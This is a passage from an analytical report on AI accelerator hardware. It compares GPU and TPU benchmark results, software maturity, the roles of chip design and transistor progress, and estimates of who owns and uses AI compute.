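| DeepSeek-MoE-16B, inference | 0.11 | 36% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, training | 3.0 | 35% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3-16B, training | 39.9 | 93% | 2% |

Perlmutter's network accounts for much of the largest gap. Its GPUs are in groups of four. The links within a group carry 300 gigabytes per second in each direction, but the network between groups carries only 25, and a training job on eight or sixteen GPUs has to use it. The same job on TPUs runs entirely over links that carry 100 gigabytes per second and can join up to 256 chips.

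Removing all the communication from the DeepSeek-V3 training runs would make the GPUs at most 14.5 times as fast. At that limit, the TPU's lead would shrink from 39.9 times to about 2.8 times, and much of the remaining lead could come from the TPU being a newer chip. Ding and colleagues also replayed their recordings in a network simulator, where doubling the number of GPUs joined by fast links cut the time per step by 54% for Llama training and 47% for DeepSeek-V3 training. Nvidia's NVL72 systems join 72 GPUs with fast links, so Perlmutter's results are weak evidence of how those systems would perform.

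The TPU's reported share of peak arithmetic speed was also higher on all five workloads, but it isn't comparable with the GPU's because the software calculates the two differently. It divides the model's operations by the length of the whole step, including communication, for GPUs, but by only the time the chip spent doing those operations for TPUs. In the DeepSeek-V3 training runs, the reported figures were 4.9% for the GPUs and 7.8% for the TPUs. Leaving out communication would raise the GPUs' figure to roughly 70%, if no communication overlapped with arithmetic.

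One of the speed figures is also doubtful. The average for Llama-3.1-8B inference on TPUs was 21 milliseconds per step, but a separate test of the same workload took 85 to 222 milliseconds, depending on the number of chips. The A100 average was 43 milliseconds. If the separate test measured the same kind of step, the TPU was at best about half as fast as the A100.

Changing the GPUs' software made as much difference as switching to the TPU. On sixteen A100s, each training step of Llama-3.1-8B took 1.50 seconds in the training program TorchTitan, with the best settings Ding and colleagues found, and 0.44 seconds in another program, Megatron-LM. The difference is 3.4-fold on identical hardware, compared with the TPU's threefold average lead in the table.

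### MLPerf, where the makers tune their own chips

Poor tuning is less of a worry in MLPerf, the benchmark that supplied the speeds in Google's comparison of the TPU v4 and the A100, because chip makers and cloud companies run the tests themselves. An industry group, MLCommons, sets the tasks and rules. The training tests measure how long a system takes to bring a model to a fixed quality. In the closed division, everyone must train the same models. Nvidia's hardware was used in 80% of that division's entries in the November 2026 round (v6.1), according to NVIDIA (2026). Only Nvidia had results for all seven tests.

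Google published ten results in that round. Six used Nvidia GPUs and four used Ironwood TPUs, as IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* reports. Three of the Ironwood results were for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, so there are, unusually, results for recent TPUs and GPUs on the same large model.

The table adds two calculations. Chip-minutes are the number of chips multiplied by the time in minutes. The last column multiplies chip-minutes by each chip's power. Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, gives 1.4 kilowatts for the GB300 and 2.3 kilowatts for Rubin, and XPU.pub estimates about 1 kilowatt for Ironwood.

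| Chip | Number | Minutes | Chip-minutes | Chip energy at rated power (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 8,182 | 191 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,223 | 192 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,131 | 330 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,239 | 163 |
| Google Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,301 | 172 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,096 | 2.62 | 10,732 | 179 |
| Google Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,926 | 232 |

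Per chip, the GB300 did about 25% more work than Ironwood at the smaller sizes, and Rubin did 2.4 times as much. For the same work, Ironwood needed about 10% less energy than the GB300 and 6% more than Rubin, but a modest error in its estimated power rating could reverse either result. Some of Rubin's speed may come from 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks. These results make it unlikely that accelerators have a large general advantage in energy efficiency for training.

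Larger systems use their chips less efficiently. Google advertises 96% scaling efficiency for Ironwood up to 4,096 chips, but its own run times imply 77% from 4,096 to 8,192 chips. The GB300's efficiency was 58% over a much larger increase, from 1,024 to 10,240 chips. The fastest of these runs last less than two minutes, so they are better evidence of how well thousands of chips can be coordinated than of performance in a training run that takes weeks.

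Google's fourth Ironwood result was for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes code and learns from how well the code works. Ironwood took 18.02 minutes with 640 chips, and Rubin took 10.44 minutes with 1,024. Rubin was only 8% faster per chip, a much smaller lead than on DeepSeek-V3, though its larger system probably lost more time to co-ordination. Arithmetic speed matters less in this test because it mixes training with decode.

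Power ratings are a poor substitute for measured power. MLPerf Endpoints, a new set of inference tests, reports each system's operating power. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives a provisional result of 41,414 tokens per second at 101 kilowatts for 32 Rubin GPUs, or about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU. Nvidia claims that Rubin does more than ten times as much work per watt as its own GB300, but the GB300 was handling 48 requests at once while Rubin handled 1,024. Koparkar doesn't compare Rubin with an accelerator.

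Accelerators have also disappeared from the older MLPerf inference tests. In *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, taekim reports that Google entered a TPU v6e in April 2025 but no TPU in the following round. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that neither Ironwood nor Cerebras appeared in April 2026. Schilling's account of the September round names only hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. A missing entry doesn't prove that a chip would have lost, but it leaves no MLPerf result for checking the fast decoding that Golden and colleagues measured on Cerebras. SemiAnalysis tests Ironwood in its own inference benchmark, but the 50% lead per dollar mentioned earlier depends on the firm's cost estimates, which it makes separately for Google and for an outside customer.

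### Missing operations and slow compilers

Software improvements change these rankings quickly. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software alone raised the GB300's inference throughput by up to 2.7 times between the September 2025 and April 2026 rounds. NVIDIA reports a further gain of up to 1.6 times by September 2026. These are best cases and may come from different models, so multiplying them would be misleading. Still, a GPU result only one round old can be a poor baseline for a new accelerator.

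Golden and colleagues tested how software affects latency. When they switched off the H100's main optimisations, such as an efficient method of computing attention, the time per token rose by up to 2.14 times, a difference as large as SambaNova's lead. On Groq, thirteen versions of the software over six months made no significant difference. The team concludes that hardware explains most of the gap between Groq and the H100, which is consistent with the speed of Groq's SRAM.

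For many accelerators, the bigger problem was getting a model to run at all. SambaNova's and Groq's software each support only a few hundred of PyTorch's operations. Groq did not support PyTorch's standard attention operation, which combines several steps to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. SambaNova supports it and ran it 1.12 times as fast as an A100. The A100 was up to seven times as fast as SambaNova on simpler operations that SambaNova's engineers had presumably optimised less.

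Compiling a model, which means translating it into instructions for a chip, also caused delays. Compiling for Groq could take more than 4,500 seconds (75 minutes), and the time grew in proportion to the number of chips. For some accelerators, compilation took up to 5,000 times as long as for GPUs. Such a wait is acceptable for a company that runs one model unchanged for months, but not for a researcher who changes the model several times a day.

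The Llama model that took a year and a half to deploy on nine Groq racks ran only in versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand, so the team could not run its own variants. Customers of Groq's online service don't have this problem because Groq has already done this work, but they can use only the models it offers.

Not all accelerators have software trouble. Golden and colleagues rate GPU software as the most mature, followed by the software for TPUs and Gaudi, then Cerebras and SambaNova, and finally Groq. Google runs its own services on TPUs, so it had reason to pay for good software long before it had many outside customers.

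### Can AI lower the cost of leaving CUDA?

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Many AI programs depend on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip, and engineers have spent years tuning kernels for CUDA. Moving to another company's chip means rewriting those kernels or relying on a compiler to generate good ones. AI coding agents could reduce the work needed for either approach.

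Schilling (2026) reports in *MLPerf Training v6.1* that coding agents now help to tune kernels, and that software alone improved AMD's training results by about 20% and Nvidia's by 20 to 85%. These figures don't separate the agents' contribution from that of human engineers. Nvidia gained at least as much as AMD, so faster tuning didn't obviously help AMD catch up.

In a related test, Ding and colleagues let a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, choose how to divide training across GPUs. The agent proposed settings, ran them, read the recording of each run and tried again. Within 15 attempts it had made TorchTitan up to 8 times as fast as at the start and Megatron-LM up to 19 times. Some of that gain must reflect poor starting settings. The agent didn't write kernels, and it worked on A100s, where the software already ran.

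Golden and colleagues suggest that language models could write optimised kernels in a fraction of the time engineers need, but they didn't test this on the chips where missing operations had delayed their work. A direct test would be to port the same model from GPUs to an accelerator with and without coding agents, then compare the engineers' hours and the model's final speed.

Even if agents make moving off CUDA much cheaper, large operators will benefit most at first. Porting a model takes roughly the same work for nine racks as for nine thousand, so a company with a huge fleet can already spread the cost over many chips. For a small customer, porting may cost more than the chips save. Cheaper porting would let more small customers leave CUDA, but agents that write good TPU kernels can also write better kernels for Nvidia's GPUs, so performance on the GPUs those customers would be leaving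 may keep rising.

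## Studies that separate chip design from transistor progress

A benchmark shows which of two chips is faster, but not whether a better design or newer transistors made it faster. The distinction matters to a company that can't use the newest process nodes, because it can copy a good design but not a leading factory. Studies that try to separate the two causes reach widely different results, mainly because they count transistors in different ways.

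### Dividing a gain in two

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, take a new chip's gain over an old one and divide it by the gain that better transistors alone should have brought:

$$\text{chip specialisation return}=\frac{\text{measured gain}}{\text{gain expected from transistors}}$$

Suppose a new chip is 12 times as fast as an old one and has four times as many transistors, each 1.5 times as fast. The transistors account for a factor of six, and the remaining factor of two is the return. It includes all gains that don't come from manufacturing, such as those from circuit design, compilers, algorithms and the choice of a GPU over a CPU.

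To estimate the gains to expect from better transistors, the two Princeton researchers built a model from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model uses a chip's process node, size, clock speed and power limit. The power limit makes a large difference at newer nodes. In the model, a 5 nm chip of 800 square millimetres could do about 1,000 times as much work as a 45 nm chip of 25 square millimetres, but an 800-watt limit reduces this to about 300 times.

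The study covers four fields. In image recognition it looks at FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture.

| Field | Chips | Total gain in speed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Dedicated chips, 130 to 16 nm | 510 (per square millimetre) | 1.7 |
| Video decoding | Dedicated chips, 180 to 28 nm | 64 | Below 1 for the fastest chips |
| Computer games | GPUs, 65 to 16 nm | 13–16 | 1.0–1.6 |
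| Image recognition | FPGAs, 28 and 20 nm | 9–24 | Up to 6 |

Bitcoin miners compute the same function over and over, which makes mining an ideal job for a specialised chip. Per square millimetre, the best dedicated miners did about 600,000 times as much work as an early CPU and about 600 times as much as the first dedicated miners. Roughly a thousandfold gain therefore came with the switch to dedicated chips, and nearly all later progress came from transistors.

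A chip with a return of 1 can still reflect good design work. A chip with 36 times as many transistors does 36 times as much work only if its designers find a way to keep them all busy, which CPU designers rarely manage. Under this measure, the benefit of that design work is counted as a gain from transistors. In simulations of accelerators for 16 tasks, Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that splitting the work among more parallel units was the largest source of speed, and they count it as a gain that depends on transistors.

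### Why returns diminish

Designers can map a fixed calculation onto a fixed number of transistors in only so many ways, and they tend to find the good ones early. In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, the two researchers describe three situations in which designers have little left to find. A simple, fixed algorithm like Bitcoin's offers few choices. Highly parallel work such as graphics gains mostly from extra units, which need extra transistors. In a field as old as video decoding, competing designs have grown similar. These same features make a task worth building an accelerator for, so the tasks that gain most from their first accelerator may gain least from later ones.

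Neural networks were an exception in 2019 because people were still finding better algorithms for them. One FPGA team used the Winograd transform, which performs small convolutions with fewer multiplications. Still, the fastest FPGA designs were ahead because they used more of the chip, and their return was no higher. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the return to level off as the field matured. They projected that image recognition on FPGAs would speed up by another factor of 2.1 to 3.4 by the time transistors stopped improving, which industry forecasts then put at 5 nm.

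Manufacturers have since passed that point, as Amazon's 3 nm Trainium3 shows. The projection was also based on only two image networks on FPGAs, so it can't set a limit for today's AI chips. Its reasoning has held up better. For example, most of the savings from tensor cores came with the first generation, as the energy accounts above show.

### How much a newer node is worth

*Defying Moore*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, approaches the problem from the other side. It estimates how much faster a design would run if its maker moved it from a 12 nm process to a 3 nm one and changed nothing else. The formula is a version of Amdahl's law:

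$$\text{speedup}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{r_{bw}}{s_{bw}}+\dfrac{r_c}{s_c}+\dfrac{r_l}{s_l}}$$

Each *r* is a share of the running time on the old chip, and each *s* is the speedup of that share. The subscripts stand for work limited by memory bandwidth, arithmetic (compute) or latency. Latency-bound operations are too small or irregular to keep either the arithmetic units or memory busy.

Bandwidth-bound work doesn't speed up, because a 12 nm chip can use the same HBM as a 3 nm one. Arithmetic speeds up by a factor of 14.5, because 6.7 times as many units fit into the same area and each runs 2.165 times as fast. Latency-bound work benefits less from extra area. The article raises 6.7 to a power between 0.25 and 1, and a power of 0.5 gives a factor of 2.6.

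The main case represents language models. The table applies it to a job that takes 100 seconds at 12 nm.

| Limited by | Time at 12 nm (seconds) | Speedup | Time at 3 nm (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 64 | 14.5 | 4.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 26 | 1 | 26 |
| Latency | 10 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Total | 100 | 2.9 | 34.3 |

The whole job runs 2.9 times as fast, far short of the eightfold gain that *Defying Moore* says people conventionally expect from three generations of manufacturing. Faster arithmetic would now help little, since even eliminating the time the new chip spends on it would raise the speedup only to 3.3 times.

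That result depends heavily on how the time is split between arithmetic and memory bandwidth. If arithmetic takes 90 of the 100 seconds and memory bandwidth takes 10, the equation gives a speedup of about 6. If arithmetic takes 10 and memory bandwidth takes 90, the speedup is 1.1. A newer node therefore speeds up long prompts and large-batch training a lot, but speeds up decode with a few users very little.

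*Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a chip that generates text, gives a physical reason for the low figure in decode. It cites a 2021 update of Horowitz's energy table, based on three generations of Google's accelerators, which found that logic improves much faster than wires and SRAM. Reaching external memory over a conventional interface took as much energy at 7 nm as at 45 nm. HBM reduced that energy through packaging rather than smaller transistors.

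### Doubts about the 2.9

The 64% share in the main case comes from a hypothetical 3 nm successor to the H100, although the equation needs shares from the older chip. *Defying Moore* also includes measurements from a 12 nm chip, Nvidia's V100, which spent 72% of its BERT training time on arithmetic-bound operations, 25% on bandwidth-bound ones and 3% on latency-bound ones. With those shares the equation gives 3.2, so using the wrong chip's shares makes little difference at 12 nm.

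It makes more difference for a designer at 7 nm, where the article puts the gain from moving to 3 nm at 1.45 times. It gets this figure by dividing the gain from 12 nm to 3 nm by the gain from 12 nm to 7 nm. This assumes that arithmetic takes a much smaller share of the time at 7 nm, because arithmetic has become faster and memory hasn't. But on the A100, a 7 nm chip, arithmetic still took 73% of the time, because Nvidia had also raised the memory bandwidth. With the A100's time shares and the article's scaling factors, moving to 3 nm makes BERT training about 2.6 times as fast.

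The factor of 14.5, by contrast, is probably too high. By the article's scaling figures, a 3 nm transistor uses 43% as much power as a 12 nm one, so 6.7 times as many of them would draw 2.9 times as much power. A chip already at its power limit couldn't run them all, let alone at twice the clock speed.

The equation did fairly well in a test on existing GPUs. It predicted that the A100 would train BERT 2.3 times as fast as the V100, and the measured figure was 2.1. For a recommendation model it predicted 1.8, and the measured figure was 1.2. But the test used the two GPUs' actual peak speeds and bandwidths, so it checked how the equation combines the three kinds of work, not whether a new node makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast.

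### Galileo, a 12 nm chip in simulation

The second half of *Defying Moore* holds the node at 12 nm and changes the design. Galileo, the resulting simulated chip, is a grid of small, simple processor cores, each with a wide arithmetic unit and its own slice of memory, but without a GPU's large register files. A small helper core in each tile of the grid sends data to other tiles before they request it, and one message can serve several tiles. A "transpose unit" rearranges matrices so that the arithmetic units receive numbers in the right order.

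The article compares two versions with Nvidia's GPUs. It classes the H100 as a 5 nm chip.

| | Galileo G7 | A100 | Galileo G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process node (nm) | 12 | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Die area (square millimetres) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| HBM (GB) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Rated power (watts) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
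| Galileo's inference speed relative to the GPU | 2.5 | | 1.4 | |
| Galileo's training speed relative to the GPU | 2.2 | | 1.1 | |

If a manufactured chip achieved this, a good design would be worth more than two generations of transistor improvements. There are several reasons to doubt that a manufactured chip would.

The H100 in the comparison is the slower, 350-watt version. The 700-watt version has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, about 1.3 times that of the 350-watt version. If actual speed rose in proportion, the G5 would be 7% faster than the 700-watt version in inference and 16% slower in training, while using half the power. The G5 trains BERT more slowly than even the 350-watt H100 because Nvidia's chip switches part of the work to 8-bit numbers, a feature Galileo could copy.

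The G7 and the A100 have nearly the same peak performance, so the G7's whole lead comes from keeping its arithmetic units busier. Better software can also keep a GPU's units busier. Dally reported that software alone made existing A100s up to 2.5 times as fast in MLPerf training over two and a half years. The G7's results come from simulation, so they don't reflect the time programmers need to optimize software for a real chip.

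The G7 also seems too small. By the article's scaling figures, it would match the A100's peak speed at 7 nm with an area of about 200 square millimetres, less than a quarter of the A100's. Google's TPU v4, a manufactured 7 nm accelerator, has a slightly lower peak speed than the A100, but its die is only about 30% smaller. This suggests that the simulation leaves out much of what a working chip needs.

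*Defying Moore* reports that the G7 does 7 times as much inference per watt as the A100, and that the G5 does 3.8 times as much as the H100. The speeds and power ratings in the table give ratios of only 3.1 and 1.4. The larger ratios are based on modelled energy per operation, and they exceed both the 1.5-fold saving in the Virgo simulations and the TPU v4's 2.2-fold advantage in Google's measurements.

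Nobody has manufactured Galileo. The workloads cover image recognition, object detection, speech, recommendations, medical scans and BERT, but none generates text token by token. The study also models each chip on its own, but a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would need at least five G7s or three G5s just to hold its weights, and exchanging data between those chips would slow them down. The design also depends on HBM, which a company barred from advanced nodes may be unable to buy.

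### Nvidia's account of its own thousandfold gain

Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally, gives transistors even less credit. In 2023, he compared the K20X, a GPU from 2012, with the H100. Peak speed had risen from 3.94 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt calls this gain Huang's Law, after Nvidia's chief executive. Dally (2026) extended the comparison to the Blackwell generation in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture at the National University of Singapore.

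| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 (10 years) | Kepler to Blackwell (12 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions (tensor cores) | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Process node | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies in one package | | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

He gave no number for complex instructions in 2026, so the 13 is what remains after dividing 5,000 by the other factors.

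These totals describe the best case for each chip. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains that Huang's law counts each GPU's peak performance in the narrowest number format it supports. The K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers, and the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers with half the weights set to zero. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* finds that machine-learning GPU performance doubles every 2.3 years, or only about 20-fold in a decade. Epoch AI analyses tensor cores separately from the older arithmetic units, so its trend leaves out the biggest jumps in Nvidia's trend.

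Part of the increase also came from drawing more power. From the A100 to the H100, peak speed on Dally's chart rose by a factor of 3.2, but peak speed per watt rose by a factor of only about 1.8.

### The same gain under different accounting

Dally's factor for the process node is small because he measures it by performance per watt. This leaves out the other benefit of a newer node, the larger number of transistors that fit on a chip. *Programmable Accelerators* (Pellauer, 2024), a set of slides by an Nvidia researcher, lists 7.1 billion transistors for the GK210, the die in Nvidia's 2014 K80, and 54.2 billion for the A100's die in 2020. Nvidia gives 208 billion for the two dies of Blackwell Ultra, 2.6 times as many as in the H100's generation.

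A rough version of Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method attributes far more of the gain to transistors. From the GK210 to the A100, transistor count grew 7.6-fold and top clock speed 1.6-fold, a combined factor of about 12. Peak speed grew about 285-fold, from 4.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second to 1,248 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. Design, number formats and sparsity together account for the remaining factor of about 23.

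The share of the gain attributed to number formats also depends on how it is calculated. Dally credits the step from 32 to 8 bits with a factor of 16, based on the energy of a multiplication. The Next Platform credits the same step with a factor of 4, because there are a quarter as many bits, and attributes a factor of 100 in the thousandfold gain to architecture. Dividing the A100's gain by that factor of 4 and by the factor of 2 from sparsity leaves only a factor of about 3 for tensor cores and all other design changes.

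Depending on the method, design other than number formats and sparsity made Nvidia's chips 3, 12.5 or 100 times as fast, although the first figure covers a shorter period. The estimates differ because the causes depend on each other. Without tensor cores and narrower numbers, a chip with 54 billion transistors would have used too much power to run them all on useful arithmetic. Nvidia also needed the extra transistors to build thousands of additional multipliers. Dally's method is more useful to an operator who is short of electricity, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff's to someone who has to build the same multipliers from larger, older transistors.

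### The area problem at future nodes

If transistors shrink more slowly, even companies with access to the best factories will need more silicon. *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026) models accelerators over the next eight process nodes, from 3 nm to A1.8 (1.8 ångströms, or 0.18 nm). To keep performance growing as it has in the past, the chips would need at least 78.4 times as much area and cost at least 117.4 times as much to make.

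At that rate, a chip would grow from 800 to about 62,700 square millimetres, nearly 90% of a standard 300 mm wafer. Cerebras already makes chips of about that size, but few buyers could afford a hundredfold rise in cost. Slower performance growth is more likely. The projection assumes a pace of improvement that customers may not insist on.

Stacking layers of silicon would add area without enlarging the chip's footprint, but it would concentrate heat. Yu and Wentzlaff find that liquid cooling can cool a limited number of layers. They also suggest making accelerators somewhat less specialised. When a chip has separate circuits for many tasks, most of those circuits are idle at any moment. A reconfigurable circuit can perform several of the tasks in turn, which saves area.

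Nvidia has a similar long-term idea. In the Singapore lecture, Dally described a future GPU with configurable blocks. A compiler would turn parts of a program into custom circuits and run the rest on ordinary GPU cores. He said the company was a long way from building it.

### Gains that come once and gains that can continue

Most of the design gains in Nvidia's account are hard to repeat. According to Dally, instruction overhead is now about 11%, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by at most about 12%.

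Number formats can still improve a little. Nvidia made 4-bit numbers accurate enough partly by cutting off the few largest values in each group, so that the 16 available values lie closer together where most of the data is. But in Dally's account, the step from 8 to 4 bits only doubled the gain from number formats, while each of the two earlier halvings quadrupled it. Dally expects to go below four bits, though he concedes that "some of the easy things have been mined". Sparsity could also provide larger gains if models tolerate more zeros.

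Putting two dies in a package is repeatable, but it uses twice the silicon and, at the same speed, about twice the power. Memory bandwidth can keep growing through new generations of HBM. Better models can also greatly reduce the computation needed on any chip. Dally's example is GoogLeNet, an image classifier that beat the earlier network VGG with about a tenth of the operations.

A designer barred from advanced nodes can obtain the one-off gains most easily. Matrix units, 4-bit formats and sparsity all work with older transistors, and Nvidia has already shown which versions are useful. Copying them can greatly improve a chip that lacks them, but it can't create a lead over Nvidia, whose chips have the same features and smaller transistors.

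The remaining disadvantage of an older node depends on the workload. With equal HBM, an older node slows decode only slightly when there are few users. In compute-bound work, a 12 nm chip could be six or more times slower than a 3 nm chip of the same design, and its owner would need more chips to make up the difference. If the scaling figures in *Defying Moore* are right, those chips would also use about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic. Chinese companies working under US export controls are testing how much of this disadvantage can be overcome in practice.

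Slower progress at the frontier would help such a designer, because each new node would widen the gap by less. A shortage of memory would hurt. If the 3 nm chip in the article's main case also had twice the memory bandwidth of the 12 nm one, its lead would grow from 2.9 times to 4.7 times.

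## Sales and ownership data: who holds AI compute

Control of AI compute depends on how many chips each company owns as well as how fast those chips are. Chip makers publish few sales figures, so the most detailed public numbers are estimates by the research group Epoch AI. These cover how many AI chips companies have sold, who owns them and how much compute the leading AI developers use.

### Estimating sales from revenue

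Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sells by dividing revenue by price. It assumes that Nvidia earns $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU on the GB200, the form in which it sells most B200s. If Nvidia earned $10 billion from GB200s in a quarter, it would have sold between 238,000 and 303,000 GPUs in that form. Other inputs are uncertain too, such as each chip generation's share of revenue. The model draws a value for each input from a plausible range, repeats the calculation many times and reports the median result with a range around it.

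Estimates of TPU numbers start with the revenue of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and about 90% of this came from Google, or some $12 billion. Dividing the Google revenue by an estimated price per TPU gives the number of chips.

A few company statements can be used to check the model's estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was less accurate. Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million chips, mostly from evidence about data centres, but Amazon later disclosed 1.4 million.

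The data also leave out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips and those of Intel, Cerebras and other small suppliers. Epoch AI thinks these omitted chips add up to less than 10% of the world's AI compute. TPU records begin only in 2023, so Epoch AI starts its ownership trend in 2024.

### H100-equivalents

To add up different chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's highest 8-bit speed by that of an H100. It uses the 16-bit speed for chips that have no 8-bit mode. Google's Ironwood counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, and a Trainium2 as about two thirds of one.

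H100-equivalents don't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, even though it has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. Epoch AI says the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

In November 2026 the group published a second measure, the Inference Performance Index. It estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once if each had 262,000 tokens in its cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's stock of AI chips grew 4.6-fold by this index in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold in 8-bit arithmetic capacity.

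Nvidia's share also depends on the measure used. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Blackwell GPUs provided 73% of inference capacity in mid-2026 but 50% of peak arithmetic. Ironwood provided about 14% of inference capacity. However, the inference figures are calculated and do not account for the quality of each chip's software. In a check with the Kimi K3 model, Nvidia's GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output.

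### Who owns the chips

Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. For 2025 it assigns about 21% of the revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta and 9% each to Amazon and Google. It assigns all TPUs made by the end of 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon.

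Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Google owned around 5 million, or a quarter, of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up almost 4 million of Google's H100-equivalents (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Chinese customers together owned just over 5% of the world total, excluding smuggled chips.

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier Epoch AI newsletter put their share at about two-thirds, up from 60%. The revision is about half as large as the rise, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its size.

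TPUs and Trainium2s make up about 4.8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. The five companies hold about 62% of the rest. This doesn't prove that custom chips caused the concentration, because Google and Amazon might have bought more GPUs instead.

More recent data cover shipments but not owners. Nvidia made 65.5% of the compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and Google's 976,000 H100-equivalents work out to about 22%. In the second quarter of 2026, Nvidia's share was 62.5% and Google's was 25.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*, which cites Epoch AI's figures.

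Google's share probably rose again in the third quarter. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, while the compute that all chip makers sell in a quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 26% a quarter, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, though, because Google was switching to more powerful chips then.

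### Owning compute and using it

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of AI compute, own very little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. Where it can, it converts the electrical capacity of their data centres, such as the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI disclosed, into H100-equivalents. The table compares these estimates with the ownership data, in millions of H100-equivalents.

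| Company | Owned | Used by its AI developers (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Google DeepMind) | about 5 | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 2.3 | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) |
| SpaceX (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 0.55 | 0.6 (0.55–0.7) |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) |

Google owned about three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, may have had less than OpenAI. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and search, advertising and other services need part of the rest. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta span wide ranges because neither Google nor Meta discloses how it divides compute between its AI lab and its other businesses.

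The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the amount of AI compute in operation at about 16 million if chips take one quarter to install, and 12 million if they take two. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of it. Likely uses of the rest include other companies' language models, recommendation systems and image generators.

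Ownership data doesn't always show who uses the compute. xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, for its own models, but in 2026 its competitor Anthropic agreed to rent all of it and now uses the chips without owning them.

Owners of compute still have power over the companies that rent it. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its planned share sale that its business could suffer if suppliers reduce, reprice or end its access to compute, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all supply Anthropic and also develop competing models. Long contracts limit what these suppliers can do, but also require Anthropic to pay Google at least $111.1 billion by 2033 and Amazon $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.

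### How accelerators reach other companies

Google long kept its TPUs in its own data centres and rented them out through its cloud. It has now started selling them as hardware but still keeps most for itself, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026).

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs. ServerNews' *Anthropic купит сотни тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Google TPU напрямую у Broadcom*, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that Anthropic would buy about 400,000 of them directly from Broadcom for about $10 billion and rent the rest from Google. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic would own 10 to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026. Anthropic is due to get a further 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*.

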